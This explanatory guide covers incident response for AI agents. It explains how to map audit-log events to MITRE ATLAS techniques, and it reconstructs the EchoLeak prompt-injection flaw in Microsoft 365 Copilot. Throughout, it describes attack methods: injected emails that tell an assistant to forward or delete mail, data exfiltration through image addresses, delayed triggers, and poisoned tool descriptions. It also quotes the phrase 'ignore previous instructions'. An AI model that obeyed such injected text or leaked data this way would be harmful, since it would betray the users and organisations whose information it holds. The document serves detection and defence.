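# Incident Response Runbooks for AI Agents: Matching Audit Events to Published Attack Techniques

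## AI agents, audit logs and runbooks: the basic terms

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as reading files, sending email or running code. A chatbot without such connections produces text for a person to use or ignore, whereas an agent plans several steps and carries them out, often with nobody checking each one. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued by Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) with agencies from four other countries, separates agents from generative AI on this basis. When an agent does harm, through a fault or because an attacker has manipulated it, a security team has to work out what happened and stop it. The team works from audit events, which are stored records of who or what did something, to which resource, and when. It may also have a runbook, which contains instructions prepared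 for responding to such incidents.

### One task and the records it leaves

When an employee asks an agent to summarise her unread email, the agent software combines her request with the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and usually a list of available tools. It sends this combined prompt to the model, which often runs on another company's computers. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so it returns structured text naming a tool, here one that fetches unread messages, and the arguments the tool needs. A single request like this from an agent to an outside function or service, together with its arguments and result, is a tool call. Many agents connect to outside tools and data through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

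The agent software then makes the call. It presents a credential to the mail server, which returns, say, twelve messages. The software adds their text to everything the model has already received and calls the model a second time. The model may now write the summary, or it may output another tool call, perhaps to open an attachment or send a reply. In that case, the software repeats these steps before anything appears on the employee's screen.

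Five systems have a chance to record some of this.

| Where | What it can record of the email task | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text that went to the model on each call, and the reply | Which employee asked, and what the tool did afterwards |
| Agent software | The order of model calls and tool calls, with errors | The text of prompts and emails, unless someone switched that on |
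| Identity system | Which account signed in or obtained a token, with what permissions | What the account did next |
| Receiving system (the mail server) | Which account opened, moved or sent which message | The prompt that led to it |
| Network | The destination, time and size of each outgoing connection | The content, if the traffic is encrypted |

These are possibilities. Each vendor decides what to keep, for how long, and how much of it a customer may see.

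Of the five, only the agent software can record the whole task. Its record is called a trace, which is the linked sequence of audit events from one agent task. OpenTelemetry is an open project that sets common formats for such records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines named operations for invoking an agent, retrieving data and executing a tool, and fields for the agent's identifier, the conversation's identifier and the model. The prompt, the model's output and the system instructions are all "opt-in", with a warning that they are likely to contain sensitive information. With default settings, a trace of the email task could therefore show that the agent called the model, fetched mail and called the model again, without including any text from the twelve messages. The format still had the status "Development" in April 2026, and software built on older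 versions still emits the older form by default, so two products that both follow the format may not produce matching records.

The identity system matters because it affects whose name appears in other systems' logs. Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* (2026) recommends a distinct identity for each agent, which can be a service identity or one derived from the user. A service identity is a type of non-human identity, meaning an account, key or token used by software rather than a person. If the agent has its own account, the mail server's logs show its actions separately from the employee's. If it acts with her permissions, the server may record its actions under her name, and an investigator has to work out which of them opened each message.

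The receiving-system log is the record kept by the system an agent acts on, such as a mail server or code host. It explains little about why the agent acted, but it does not depend on the agent's own software being uncompromised or working properly. A team will normally want both this log and the trace. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends storing session or correlation identifiers that tie activity together, which the team can use to join the two records. A mail server may well never receive the agent's conversation identifier, in which case the team has to match account names and timestamps. This is slower, and it becomes unreliable when one account runs many tasks at once.

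### Prompt injection

Suppose an attacker sent one of the twelve messages. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of an email that tells the recipient's assistant to forward all password reset messages to an outside address and then delete them. The model may follow these instructions even though the employee asked only for a summary.

Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term prompt injection for this mixing of trusted and untrusted text. In indirect prompt injection, an agent reads content with hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent, only a way to put text where the agent will find it, such as in an email, a web page or a CV. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the agent. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is a Prompt Injection Attack?* gives the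 example of a user who asks a security chatbot for a list of admin passwords instead of the usual summary of alerts, though it adds that a properly secured chatbot would have strict safeguards against this.

People use these terms inconsistently. Willison uses "jailbreaking" only for users tricking a model into saying something its maker forbids, which he considers a separate problem that developers too often confuse with prompt injection. Responders can see the practical difference between direct and indirect injection in the logs. After a direct injection, the account that sent the prompt belongs to the suspect or to someone whose account the suspect has taken over, while after an indirect injection it belongs to the victim and the attacker's words are somewhere in the retrieved content.

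*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack to explain why models are vulnerable to it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name on a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which passes the command and the data separately so that the database never treats data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the system prompt, the employee's request and the attacker's email as the same kind of text, in one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts the next token.

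Developers can make these attacks less likely to succeed by marking which passages are data, or by training models to give some instructions priority over others. David C argues that such measures impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that has none, and that it is "very possible" there may never be a complete cure. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged system that a less privileged outsider can trick into misusing its powers. Willison is also unimpressed by products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep rephrasing until one gets through. Whether they are right about the long run is an open question, but if some attacks succeed, someone has to be able to notice them.

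### Exfiltration

Exfiltration means moving data out of an organisation without permission. Willison argues that an agent can easily be used for this when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Being able to read an inbox gives an email agent the first two, because the inbox holds the owner's correspondence and anyone can write to it, and permission to send mail gives it the third.

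Stolen data can leave in ways much less obvious than a sent message. Willison points out that any web request can carry it, including a request to load an image or one triggered when a user clicks a link. An injected instruction might tell the model to include in its summary an image whose web address contains text from a private email. When the image loads on the employee's screen, the text goes to the attacker's server. Her mail server has sent nothing, the agent's trace may show no tool call for the request, and the connection may appear only in the network's records.

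Willison listed fourteen earlier reports of this pattern in commercial products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025, and three more from the weeks before he wrote. Researchers reported these weaknesses, so the list is evidence of how common the flaw was, but little evidence of how often criminals used it. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route by which data left. Those fixes protect the vendors' products but not a company that connects its own set of tools, which MCP makes easy.

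Removing one of the three ingredients prevents this kind of theft, but an agent that can't send data out can still do damage. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that reads a CV containing a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. The employer ends up with a manipulated decision even though no data leaves.

### From a stored record to a response

Logging, detection and response are separate activities, and an organisation can have the first without the other two. Logging stores events. Detection uses rules, which automatically test incoming events and raise an alert when an event meets their conditions. These rules generally run inside a SIEM (security information and event management), the system in which a security team collects its logs. Many rules carry the name of an attack technique from a public catalogue, either MITRE ATT&CK for ordinary computer systems or MITRE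 ATLAS for AI systems. Response is what people, or programs acting for them, do about the alert. If the mail server records at 09:14 that the agent's account forwarded a password reset message to a stranger, but no rule tests for that, the organisation has a log entry and doesn't know that anything is wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a hypothetical team that discovers a prompt injection attack has been succeeding against its AI assistant for three weeks. The Alliance thinks very few security organisations have a documented response for that situation.

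The response runs in a cycle: prepare, detect, contain, remove, recover and learn. For the email agent, preparing means deciding what to log and who may switch the agent off. Once an alert comes in, the team contains the incident, which means stopping it from spreading, for example by disabling a tool or revoking a credential. The Isle of Man centre matches the action to the type of incident. If data is leaking, the centre would disable the connector to the affected source. If an agent is misusing its tools, it would remove them or restrict the agent to read-only ones, and replace the agent's tokens. Removal here includes finding the attacker's message in every mailbox the agent can read, because otherwise the next request for a summary may restart the incident. During recovery, the team restores deleted mail and gradually gives the agent its functions back. Learning might produce a new detection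 rule. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US standards institute NIST, recommends sharing lessons as they arise instead of saving them for the end.

Teams write incident response procedures in playbooks and runbooks, but the industry does not agree on how the two differ. Rootly's *Runbook vs playbook* describes a runbook as the exact procedure for one technical task and a playbook as a guide to a whole class of situations. Splunk's *Introduction to Runbooks* distinguishes them similarly, while Sumo Logic says there is no difference. All three companies sell software in this field. The distinction is worth keeping, with a slight change. A playbook is the overall plan for one type of incident, such as data theft through an agent. A runbook sets out the ordered steps, owners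 and decisions for carrying out that playbook, such as who revokes the mail token, what they check first, and when they call the lawyers.

### How an agent incident differs

Most of what experienced responders know still applies to AI agents. On its security blog, Microsoft lists clear ownership, early escalation and containment before investigation among the habits that carry over. But three features of agents disrupt the usual routine.

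The actions in such an incident come from a valid account. In the email example, the agent signed in correctly and used permissions that somebody had granted it. Nobody guessed a password or installed malware, so alerts for failed logins and malicious files would not fire. The incident shows up as a mismatch between the task and the actions, since a request for a summary does not call for forwarding mail. A rule can test for that mismatch only if the records contain both the task and the actions. David C expects attackers to need several tries to get an injection right, so a run of failed tool calls could also be an early sign.

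Investigators can reproduce a failure in conventional software by giving the same program the same input, but a model may respond differently to the same prompt. If a responder gives a suspicious email back to the agent and gets a harmless summary, that doesn't show the email is safe. Similarly, one clean run after a fix is little evidence that the fix works. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* calls for a period of monitoring after each stage of repair, with tests under varied conditions. The record of the original run can also be irreplaceable, because the team may be unable to reproduce it.

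Finally, some of the evidence is hard to detect because it is ordinary text. The attack in the email example is a polite English sentence, so there is no malicious file whose fingerprint a scanner could look up. Searching the logs for a known phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" finds only attacks that use that phrase. Someone may have to read what the agent read, but that text is often missing because AI systems commonly keep few logs, and keep them briefly, to protect privacy. Where full prompts are too sensitive to store, the Isle of Man centre suggests keeping a redacted copy, or a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) together with the time, user and model. A hash can confirm that the agent received an exact text the team already has, but it can't be used to recover an unknown instruction.

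## Matching log events to published attack techniques

Responders who find a suspicious event need a name for it that other teams will recognise. For attacks on AI systems, they can use *ATLAS* (2026), which the US non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains. If an analyst tags an alert AML.T0086, colleagues elsewhere can look up the same behaviour, and a manager can count such alerts each quarter. But the tag doesn't show that an attack took place, and the analyst still has to decide how far the records support that conclusion.

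### How ATLAS is organised

ATLAS groups attacks by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at a given stage. The July 2026 release has sixteen tactics, running roughly from Reconnaissance to Impact. Fourteen have counterparts in MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparation such as training a stand-in model to practise on.

Each tactic contains techniques, and some techniques have sub-techniques. LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), for example, has three: Direct (AML.T0051.000), Indirect (AML.T0051.001) and Triggered (AML.T0051.002), where a later user action or system event activates the injection. A technique can also belong to several tactics. MITRE places AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) under Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement, so a dashboard that counts alerts by tactic may count one tool call three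 times.

Case studies describe how people have used the techniques. MITRE labels each case an Incident or an Exercise, which matters because many of the agent cases are demonstrations by researchers. Each technique also has a maturity label. Roughly, Feasible means the attack ought to work, Demonstrated means researchers have shown it working, and Realized means criminals or spies have used it.

For example, the three forms of AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) have different labels. Hiding malicious behaviour in a tool's code is labelled Realized because someone did it with a fake email tool in 2025. Hiding instructions in a tool's description is labelled Demonstrated, and having the tool return malicious text when the agent calls it is labelled only Feasible.

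A team can use a technique's maturity rating to decide which detection rules to write first, but shouldn't use it to exclude techniques. MITRE still rates indirect prompt injection as Demonstrated, so a team that ignored everything below Realized would miss the most obvious explanation for an email agent that suddenly starts forwarding mail.

### The agent techniques are mostly new

ATLAS dates from 2020, and its entries for prompt injection and tool invocation date from October 2023. Most of its material on agents came later. At least fourteen entries were created on 30 September 2025, including those for poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration and exfiltrating data through its tools. In the next two months, MITRE added a Lateral Movement tactic, along with techniques for delayed instructions, web pages that bait browsing agents, and destruction of data through tools. In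 January 2026, it added techniques in which attackers deploy their own agents or use agents as a channel for sending commands. It added tool poisoning in March and three sub-techniques of tool poisoning on 31 July.

Much of this came from the Secure AI project, run by a MITRE research centre with companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The project also moved ATLAS to monthly releases. These counts depend on how much work went into the catalogue as well as on what attackers did, so they are a poor measure of how fast attacks are growing.

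### What an event has to contain

An analyst can't match an event to a technique if the record contains only "tool call, 09:14, success". Ten fields provide most of the information needed for a match. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, lists twelve attributes, and the table compares them with these ten fields.

| Field | Why a responder needs it | Nearest CoSAI attribute |
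|---|---|---|
| Time | To put records from several systems in order | timestamp |
| Identity | To separate the person, the agent and the account it used | identity (a user or a machine) |
| Session | To collect every event from one task | trace_id/session_id |
| Prompt | To know what the user asked for | prompt_text |
| Retrieved documents | To find text that an outsider may have written | retrieved_docs |
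| Tool name | To know what kind of action the agent took | tool_calls |
| Arguments | To see the recipient, file or search term | tool_calls, with no attribute of their own |
| Result | To know whether the action worked and what came back | tool_calls, with no attribute of its own |
| Approval | To know whether a person agreed, and to what | None |
| Parent step | To see which step led to this one | None |

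CoSAI presents its list as "some of the" essential attributes, so the absence of approval and parent steps doesn't mean CoSAI considers them unimportant. Because the list covers AI systems in general, it includes response time, model confidence and drift (a gradual change in a model's inputs or outputs), which help little in finding out who told an agent to send an email. It also includes the model's reply, which the ten fields leave out and which a team needs for one type of exfiltration described below.

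OpenTelemetry's format records the order of events better. Each step in its traces is a span, a timed record that can include the identifier of the step that started it. But the default settings leave out the prompt and the model's output, and a team will probably need to define its own field for approval.

The approval field should record what the approver saw as well as their answer. MITRE notes that a model may receive a fuller description of a tool than the user interface displays, so a person can approve a tool without seeing the malicious part of its description. An entry that records only "approved: yes" would make that approval look like informed consent.

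*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covers 116 papers and offers designers and regulators a schema for logging an agent's actions. It also gives a reason to add an eleventh field. Chu separates attacks that finish within one session from attacks that persist across sessions in the agent's memory. An instruction may enter memory weeks before the agent acts on it, and a session identifier can't connect the two events. Each memory entry therefore needs a record of the session and the text that produced it. MITRE gives similar advice under the heading Memory Hardening. Chu found no benchmark that tests cross-session attacks, so there is little evidence on how well any logging scheme catches them.

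### Twelve patterns and their candidate techniques

The techniques in this table come from ATLAS. The log sources, innocent explanations and deciding evidence are working suggestions that a team should adapt to its own systems.

| Event pattern | Log source | Candidate technique | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text contains instructions to an AI model | Agent trace, mail server | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | A security newsletter quotes an attack | Whether the agent's next steps match the instructions |
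| The agent calls a tool that the request didn't need | Agent trace | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | A vague request, or a roundabout plan | Everything the model had received before the call |
| After reading private data, the agent writes to a new outside address | Agent trace, receiving system | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | The user has a new customer | The prompt, the approval and the content sent |
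| A reply contains a link or image address with a long coded string, and a device then contacts that site | Model's reply, web proxy | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) | An ordinary tracking or download link | The decoded string, compared with the retrieved data |
| The agent saves a new instruction to memory after reading outside content | Memory store | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000) | The user asked it to remember a preference | The text and step that produced the entry |
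| Someone changes the system prompt or turns off an approval step | Configuration log | Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) | A planned update | The change request, and the account that made the change |
| The agent searches many files for passwords or keys | Agent trace, document store | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098) | A developer wants setup instructions | The prompt, and later use of any key it found |
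| A user asks the agent to list its tools | Prompt log | Discover AI Agent Configuration: Tool Definitions (AML.T0084.001) | Curiosity | What the same account did next |
| A tool's description changes after the company approved it | Saved copies of tool definitions | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Definition and Instructions (AML.T0110.000) | A routine update | A comparison of the old and new text |
| The mail server has a recipient that the tool call lacks | Agent trace, mail server | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Implementation (AML.T0110.001) | An archiving rule adds a copy | The tool's code and the mail server's rules |
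| The agent's account deletes many records | Receiving system | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101) | A scheduled clean-up, or a mistake by the agent | The request, the approval and any injected text |
| Someone uses the agent's token from an unfamiliar network, and no trace matches | Identity system, receiving system | Application Access Token (AML.T0091.000) | The vendor moved its servers | The vendor's address list and its own traces |

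Almost none of these patterns is suspicious by itself. For example, a new employee might sensibly ask an agent what tools it has. Chu argues that agents can cause harm through a combination of individually permitted actions. In such cases, a rule that checks one event at a time will either miss the attack or raise alerts about normal work.

Even clear injection text in a retrieved document is weak evidence of a successful attack. In *SoK*, a study of how attackers word prompt injections, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) found that only about 2% of the distinct attempts in two public attack competitions achieved their goal. Competitors submit a lot of failed experiments, so the rate in a real company could be quite different. Still, an agent that browses widely will probably encounter some attack text, and they cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections. The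 incident record should have separate entries for the attempt and for what the agent did afterwards.

### Exfiltration with and without a tool event

Two of the techniques in the table have the same result but leave very different records. In one, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086), the agent puts the stolen data in the arguments of a tool that can write or send. Besides email, MITRE's examples include editing a document, updating a customer record and generating an image or video, all of which a rule that watches only outgoing mail would miss. If the trace records the arguments, an analyst can see what data left and where it went, and check this against the receiving system's log.

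In LLM Response Rendering (ATLAS AML.T0077), data is stolen through an image's web address, which may leave no tool call in the trace. To detect it, a team needs the raw text of the reply and a network record of the image request. If the vendor's servers, rather than the employee's device, fetch the image, the company's own network log may not include that request.

A screenshot or copy of the conversation is a poor substitute for the raw reply, because the app hides the data when it displays the image. An attacker with access to the account can also delete or edit earlier messages. MITRE lists this as a separate technique, Manipulate User LLM Chat History (AML.T0092).

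Data can leave through the agent's replies (AML.T0077) even when a search of the trace for exfiltration through tool calls (AML.T0086) finds nothing. If the team hasn't stored the replies, it should report that it couldn't check for this route.

### One event can fit several techniques

If the trace shows that a tool returned text with instructions for the agent to email a customer list to a stranger, the matching attack technique depends on where the text came from.

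If the text was in the company's document store, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) fits. If an attacker put it there through a public form or a shared inbox, MITRE says Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) may apply too. If the agent fetched the text directly from the attacker's website, the technique may instead be Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078). If a malicious tool made up the text, the Runtime Response form of tool poisoning (AML.T0110.002) fits. All of these can deliver an indirect prompt injection, so AML.T0051.001 may also apply in each case.

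Depending on the source, the team would delete a poisoned document, filter a public form, block a website or remove a tool. An analyst who can't yet identify the source should keep all the candidates and write down what would distinguish them, because picking one early could send responders to clean up the wrong system.

Intent is even harder to determine, because software doesn't log it. CoSAI uses the incident type "Rogue Agentic AI" for an agent that takes unexpected actions. Its example is an agent that closes a curtain when a user says a harmless "thanks". A case study in ATLAS is similar but involves an attacker. Researchers at SafeBreach, a security company, put instructions in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the user asked Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming events, Gemini read the title, and a later reply such as "Thanks" triggered the instructions. The researchers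 used this to control windows, lights and a boiler, among other things.

An investigator whose log started at "Thanks" would see only a malfunctioning assistant, because the evidence of an attack, the calendar title, reached the model earlier in the conversation. MITRE calls this technique Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (AML.T0094). It can get past a safeguard that blocks tools only during the turn in which the agent reads untrusted content. An analyst who checks only the parent step would also miss it, since anything still in the conversation can influence what the model does next.

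### Grading an invented trace

Analysts can avoid some false certainty by grading each match. "Observed" means stored records show the behaviour. "Inferred" means the records fit the behaviour and make it likely, but a link in the evidence is missing. "Unsupported" means the claim fits the account of the incident, but no record supports it.

The following trace is invented. An employee has asked an email agent for a summary, and the agent has its own account.

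| Event | Time | Recorded by | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:05 | Agent software | Employee's prompt: "Summarise my unread email" |
| 2 | 10:02:07 | Agent software | Mail tool returned twelve messages; software stored their identifiers but not their text |
| 3 | 10:02:15 | Agent software | File search for "supplier bank details" returned one spreadsheet |
| 4 | 10:02:24 | Agent software | Mail tool called to send the spreadsheet to an outside address; no approval required |
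| 5 | 10:02:25 | Mail server | Agent's account sent one attachment to the same address |

ATLAS describes techniques as actions by adversaries, but no event here identifies an adversary, so the grades below apply to the agent's behaviour. The claim that someone meant to steal the file is graded separately.

| Claim | Closest technique | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent collected company data through a tool | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools (AML.T0085.001) | Observed | Event 3 records the search and the file |
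| A tool call sent the data outside the company | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Observed | Events 4 and 5 agree, and come from different systems |
| One of the messages told the agent to do this | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Inferred | A summary needed neither action, and both came after the messages, but their text is missing |
| Someone outside intended to steal the file | None | Inferred | An injection would imply this, but the recipient is still unknown |
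| The agent searched for login credentials | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098) | Unsupported | Bank details aren't login credentials |
| An attacker left instructions in the agent's memory | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000) | Unsupported | The trace has no memory event |

The last grade would mean more if the team knew that its software logs memory changes. If the software doesn't, the missing event isn't evidence for or against a change, and someone should inspect the memory itself.

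More evidence could raise or lower these grades. The mail server still has the twelve messages, and event 2 lists their identifiers. If one of them contains a request for bank details and the same outside address as event 4, the team would have both the instruction and the matching action, and could reasonably raise the injection to observed. The model's reason for acting would still be an inference. Alternatively, the employee might explain that she had set up a standing instruction to send that spreadsheet to the company's accountant. In that case, there would have been no attack, even though the first two behaviours would still be in the records.

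A team shouldn't wait for every grade to reach "observed" before it acts. Events 4 and 5 are enough to justify suspending the agent's permission to send mail while someone checks the recipient. The grades matter more later, when the team tells customers or a regulator what happened. Cunningham and Dotter's centre also has a research project on ambiguous techniques, which addresses a similar problem with minimum telemetry requirements and a confidence score.

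### Where ATLAS gives little help

ATT&CK's detection strategies list the log sources to examine for a technique. ATLAS technique entries have no such field. The closest equivalent is a general mitigation, AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024), which recommends recording model inputs and outputs, the agent's intermediate steps, data access, tool use, installation commands and the agent's identity. The list is sensible, but it doesn't link individual techniques to specific records.

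Some ATLAS techniques link to an ATT&CK counterpart, and teams can reuse the log sources listed there. For example, Application Access Token (AML.T0091.000) links to T1550.001. Prompt injection, agent tool invocation, tool poisoning and the two exfiltration techniques have no such link, so teams have to work out their own log sources for the attacks most specific to agents.

Coverage of MCP has improved since 2025, although MCP has no category of its own. MITRE includes MCP servers and tools in its definition of tool poisoning, whose sub-techniques leave different traces. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a tool whose description told the agent to read files containing credentials and put their contents in one of the tool's inputs. Those contents would appear in the arguments recorded in the trace. A malicious description can also change how the agent uses a trusted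 tool, even if the agent never calls the malicious one. In that case, the team needs a copy of every tool description the model received.

The fake email tool from 2025 is harder to detect from the agent's own records. Somebody published a package on a public code registry under the name of Postmark, an email delivery service. The early versions worked as expected, and the package passed 1,000 downloads a week. A later version blind-copied the attacker on every message. The model made a normal request to send an email and the tool's code changed it afterwards, so the agent's trace could look clean while the mail provider's log would have the extra recipient. A team can catch this by comparing the two logs, but more detailed logging of the model's prompts wouldn't help.

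### Other vocabularies

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, has put prompt injection at the top of its list for language model applications in every edition since 2023. It has a separate list for agents, with broad headings such as Agent Goal Hijack and Tool Misuse. These headings work well in a design review or a report to management, but they are too coarse for matching events, since "tool misuse" could cover half the patterns in the table above.

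Converting between the lists is also unreliable. Damianakis and Psounis found that ATLAS, OWASP's lists and a taxonomy from NIST classify attacks by different criteria and share little beyond the split between direct and indirect injection. They propose another scheme, with six classes based on how the attacker constructs the text. One class covers text formatted to look as if it came from the system prompt. The scheme could help someone searching stored prompts, but it doesn't help with tool calls, which ATLAS handles better. It is probably simplest to tag events with ATLAS techniques and add an OWASP category only where an audience asks for one.

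### When the catalogue changes

A new ATLAS release can make a saved mapping out of date. In earlier releases, AML.T0058 was Publish Poisoned Models. The July 2026 file has no entry with that number, but it has a broader technique, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115), with sub-techniques for datasets, models and agent tools. A rule with the old tag will keep running, but an analyst who looks up the number in the current file will find nothing.

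Splitting a technique into sub-techniques leaves older tags too broad. An analyst who tagged an incident AML.T0110 in April 2026 had no sub-techniques to choose from, so someone has to reread the evidence to determine which of the three now applies. A chart of monthly alerts could also show tool poisoning falling in August merely because analysts had started using the new, narrower tags.

MITRE's own cross-references can be wrong. The July entry on using stolen web cookies links to AML.T0103 for the theft itself, but that number belongs to Deploy AI Agent. The correct number is AML.T0113. The names in the text are right, so a reader can spot the mistake, but a program that stored only the number would record the wrong technique.

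ATT&CK changes too, most recently in April 2026, and ATLAS stores ATT&CK identifiers in many of its entries. A team that uses both catalogues must follow two sets of revisions. It should save each mapping with the technique's name, its identifier, the release it came from, the events behind it and the grade. The release label is safer than the date, because the July file lists 27 May as the collection's last change, although some of its entries date from 31 July. When a new release comes out, the team can compare the identifiers in its rules with the new list and review any that have disappeared or changed. For closed incidents, it should keep the original tag and add the new one beside it, so that a later reader can see what the analyst meant at the time.

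## Microsoft 365 Copilot: a data leak by email and a missing file-access record

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the emails, files and chats they are allowed to open and passes what it finds to a language model. In 2025, outside researchers reported two flaws in it. One, EchoLeak, let a stranger steal company data by sending an email. The other left file names out of the log a company would use to investigate such a theft. Microsoft runs the whole product, so its customers can investigate only with the records Microsoft gives them.

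### EchoLeak's discovery and repair

Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft made its first repairs in April and completed the fix in May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public list of software vulnerabilities.

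Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 (critical) on the ten-point CVSS severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Both scores are for an attack that requires no account and no action by the victim. Microsoft's score is higher because it includes harm beyond the faulty component and a small effect on data integrity, which the database's score leaves out. Many teams set repair deadlines by severity score, but they had no patch to apply for EchoLeak.

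There is no known case of criminals using EchoLeak, and in MITRE's terms it was an Exercise rather than an Incident. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild, and the US cyber security agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation the same week. Microsoft runs both Copilot and the service through which the data left, so it was well placed to check, but the CVE entry doesn't explain how it did so, and customers couldn't repeat the check.

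*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) presents the attack as a first for a major AI application. "Zero-click" means that the employee doesn't have to open a link, though she does have to use Copilot. The general pattern was older, since Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* lists an August 2024 demonstration in which Copilot found sensitive data and leaked it through Bing search results. Aim Security was also selling a product to block such attacks, so its claims of novelty call for some caution, but Microsoft confirmed the flaw itself.

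### The attack as a series of records

This reconstruction combines Ravia's account of the attack with Microsoft's later descriptions of its logs. Ravia published no audit records from the tests, so the reconstruction describes what the logs should have contained.

The attack began when an email arrived from outside the company. The mail log would have recorded its sender, recipient, time and identifier. The email had no malicious attachment, looked like ordinary business correspondence, and got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting text meant to manipulate an AI system. The nearest ATLAS technique is LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001). The injection was only an attempt at this stage, since nothing would happen until somebody used Copilot.

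Perhaps days later, the employee asked Copilot a question about her work. Copilot would have added an interaction record to the audit log in Microsoft Purview, the company's set of compliance tools. The record would have contained her account, the time, the application she was using, and identifiers for her question and the answer, but not the text of either. Asking a question is normal use, so no attack technique applies to this event.

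To answer her, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal material. The AccessedResources field in the same interaction record should have listed the email and each file. This event fits both the injection technique and Data from AI Services (AML.T0085). It is probably the best evidence available to a customer, because it connects an outsider's message and company data to the same task.

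A record of Copilot reading outside emails and internal files together would still make a poor alert by itself, because anyone who asks Copilot to catch up on a project may cause this. But Aim Labs wrote its email so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. An outside email that keeps appearing in the records of unrelated conversations would be more suspicious. Analysts could count how often each outside email appears, although a popular newsletter might appear often too.

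Copilot's answer then included an image whose web address contained the stolen data. This fits LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077), the technique in which displaying a reply sends data out. The interaction record would have held only an identifier for the answer, so an investigator would have needed the compliance copy that Microsoft stores in the employee's mailbox to read it. Her memory wouldn't have helped much, because she would have seen at most what looked like a broken image, and the attacker had instructed Copilot not to mention the email.

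Finally, her browser or app requested the image automatically. Copilot's page accepted images only from approved addresses, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from elsewhere. The request went to that service, which then contacted the attacker's server. The company's network log would have shown a connection to Microsoft, which an office makes thousands of times a day. The stolen text was in the full web address, which a company can see only if it decrypts its own web traffic. The connection from Microsoft to the attacker was outside the company's network.

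A rule that looks for devices contacting unfamiliar sites would therefore have missed EchoLeak. Network logs were even less useful in ShadowLeak, a related demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to a user's Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the research agent sent the request from the provider's side, so the user's browser and the company's devices might have no record of it. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated tests.

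### Why a tool call didn't carry the data

Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so telling it to forward a document would have failed. The attack used Copilot's reply instead, and the employee's software sent the data when it tried to display the image.

This matters when a team reviews an assistant's permissions, because the display software gave Copilot a way to send data to a stranger that a list of its tools would not have shown. A reviewer relying on that list might have concluded that Copilot lacked the last of Willison's three ingredients, a way to communicate externally.

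Working out what had leaked would also have been difficult. According to Ravia, the attack could have leaked anything the model had received, including earlier messages in the conversation and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The files listed in one interaction record might be only part of what leaked. An investigator would need the model's answer containing the image address. Without it, they would have to treat the entire conversation as exposed.

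A customer who discovered the attack before May 2025 would have had few ways to stop it. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented it. As ordinary containment steps, the customer could have deleted the email from every mailbox and suspended Copilot for its recipients while Microsoft investigated. Microsoft's prompt-abuse playbook came out in March 2026, too late to help with these steps.

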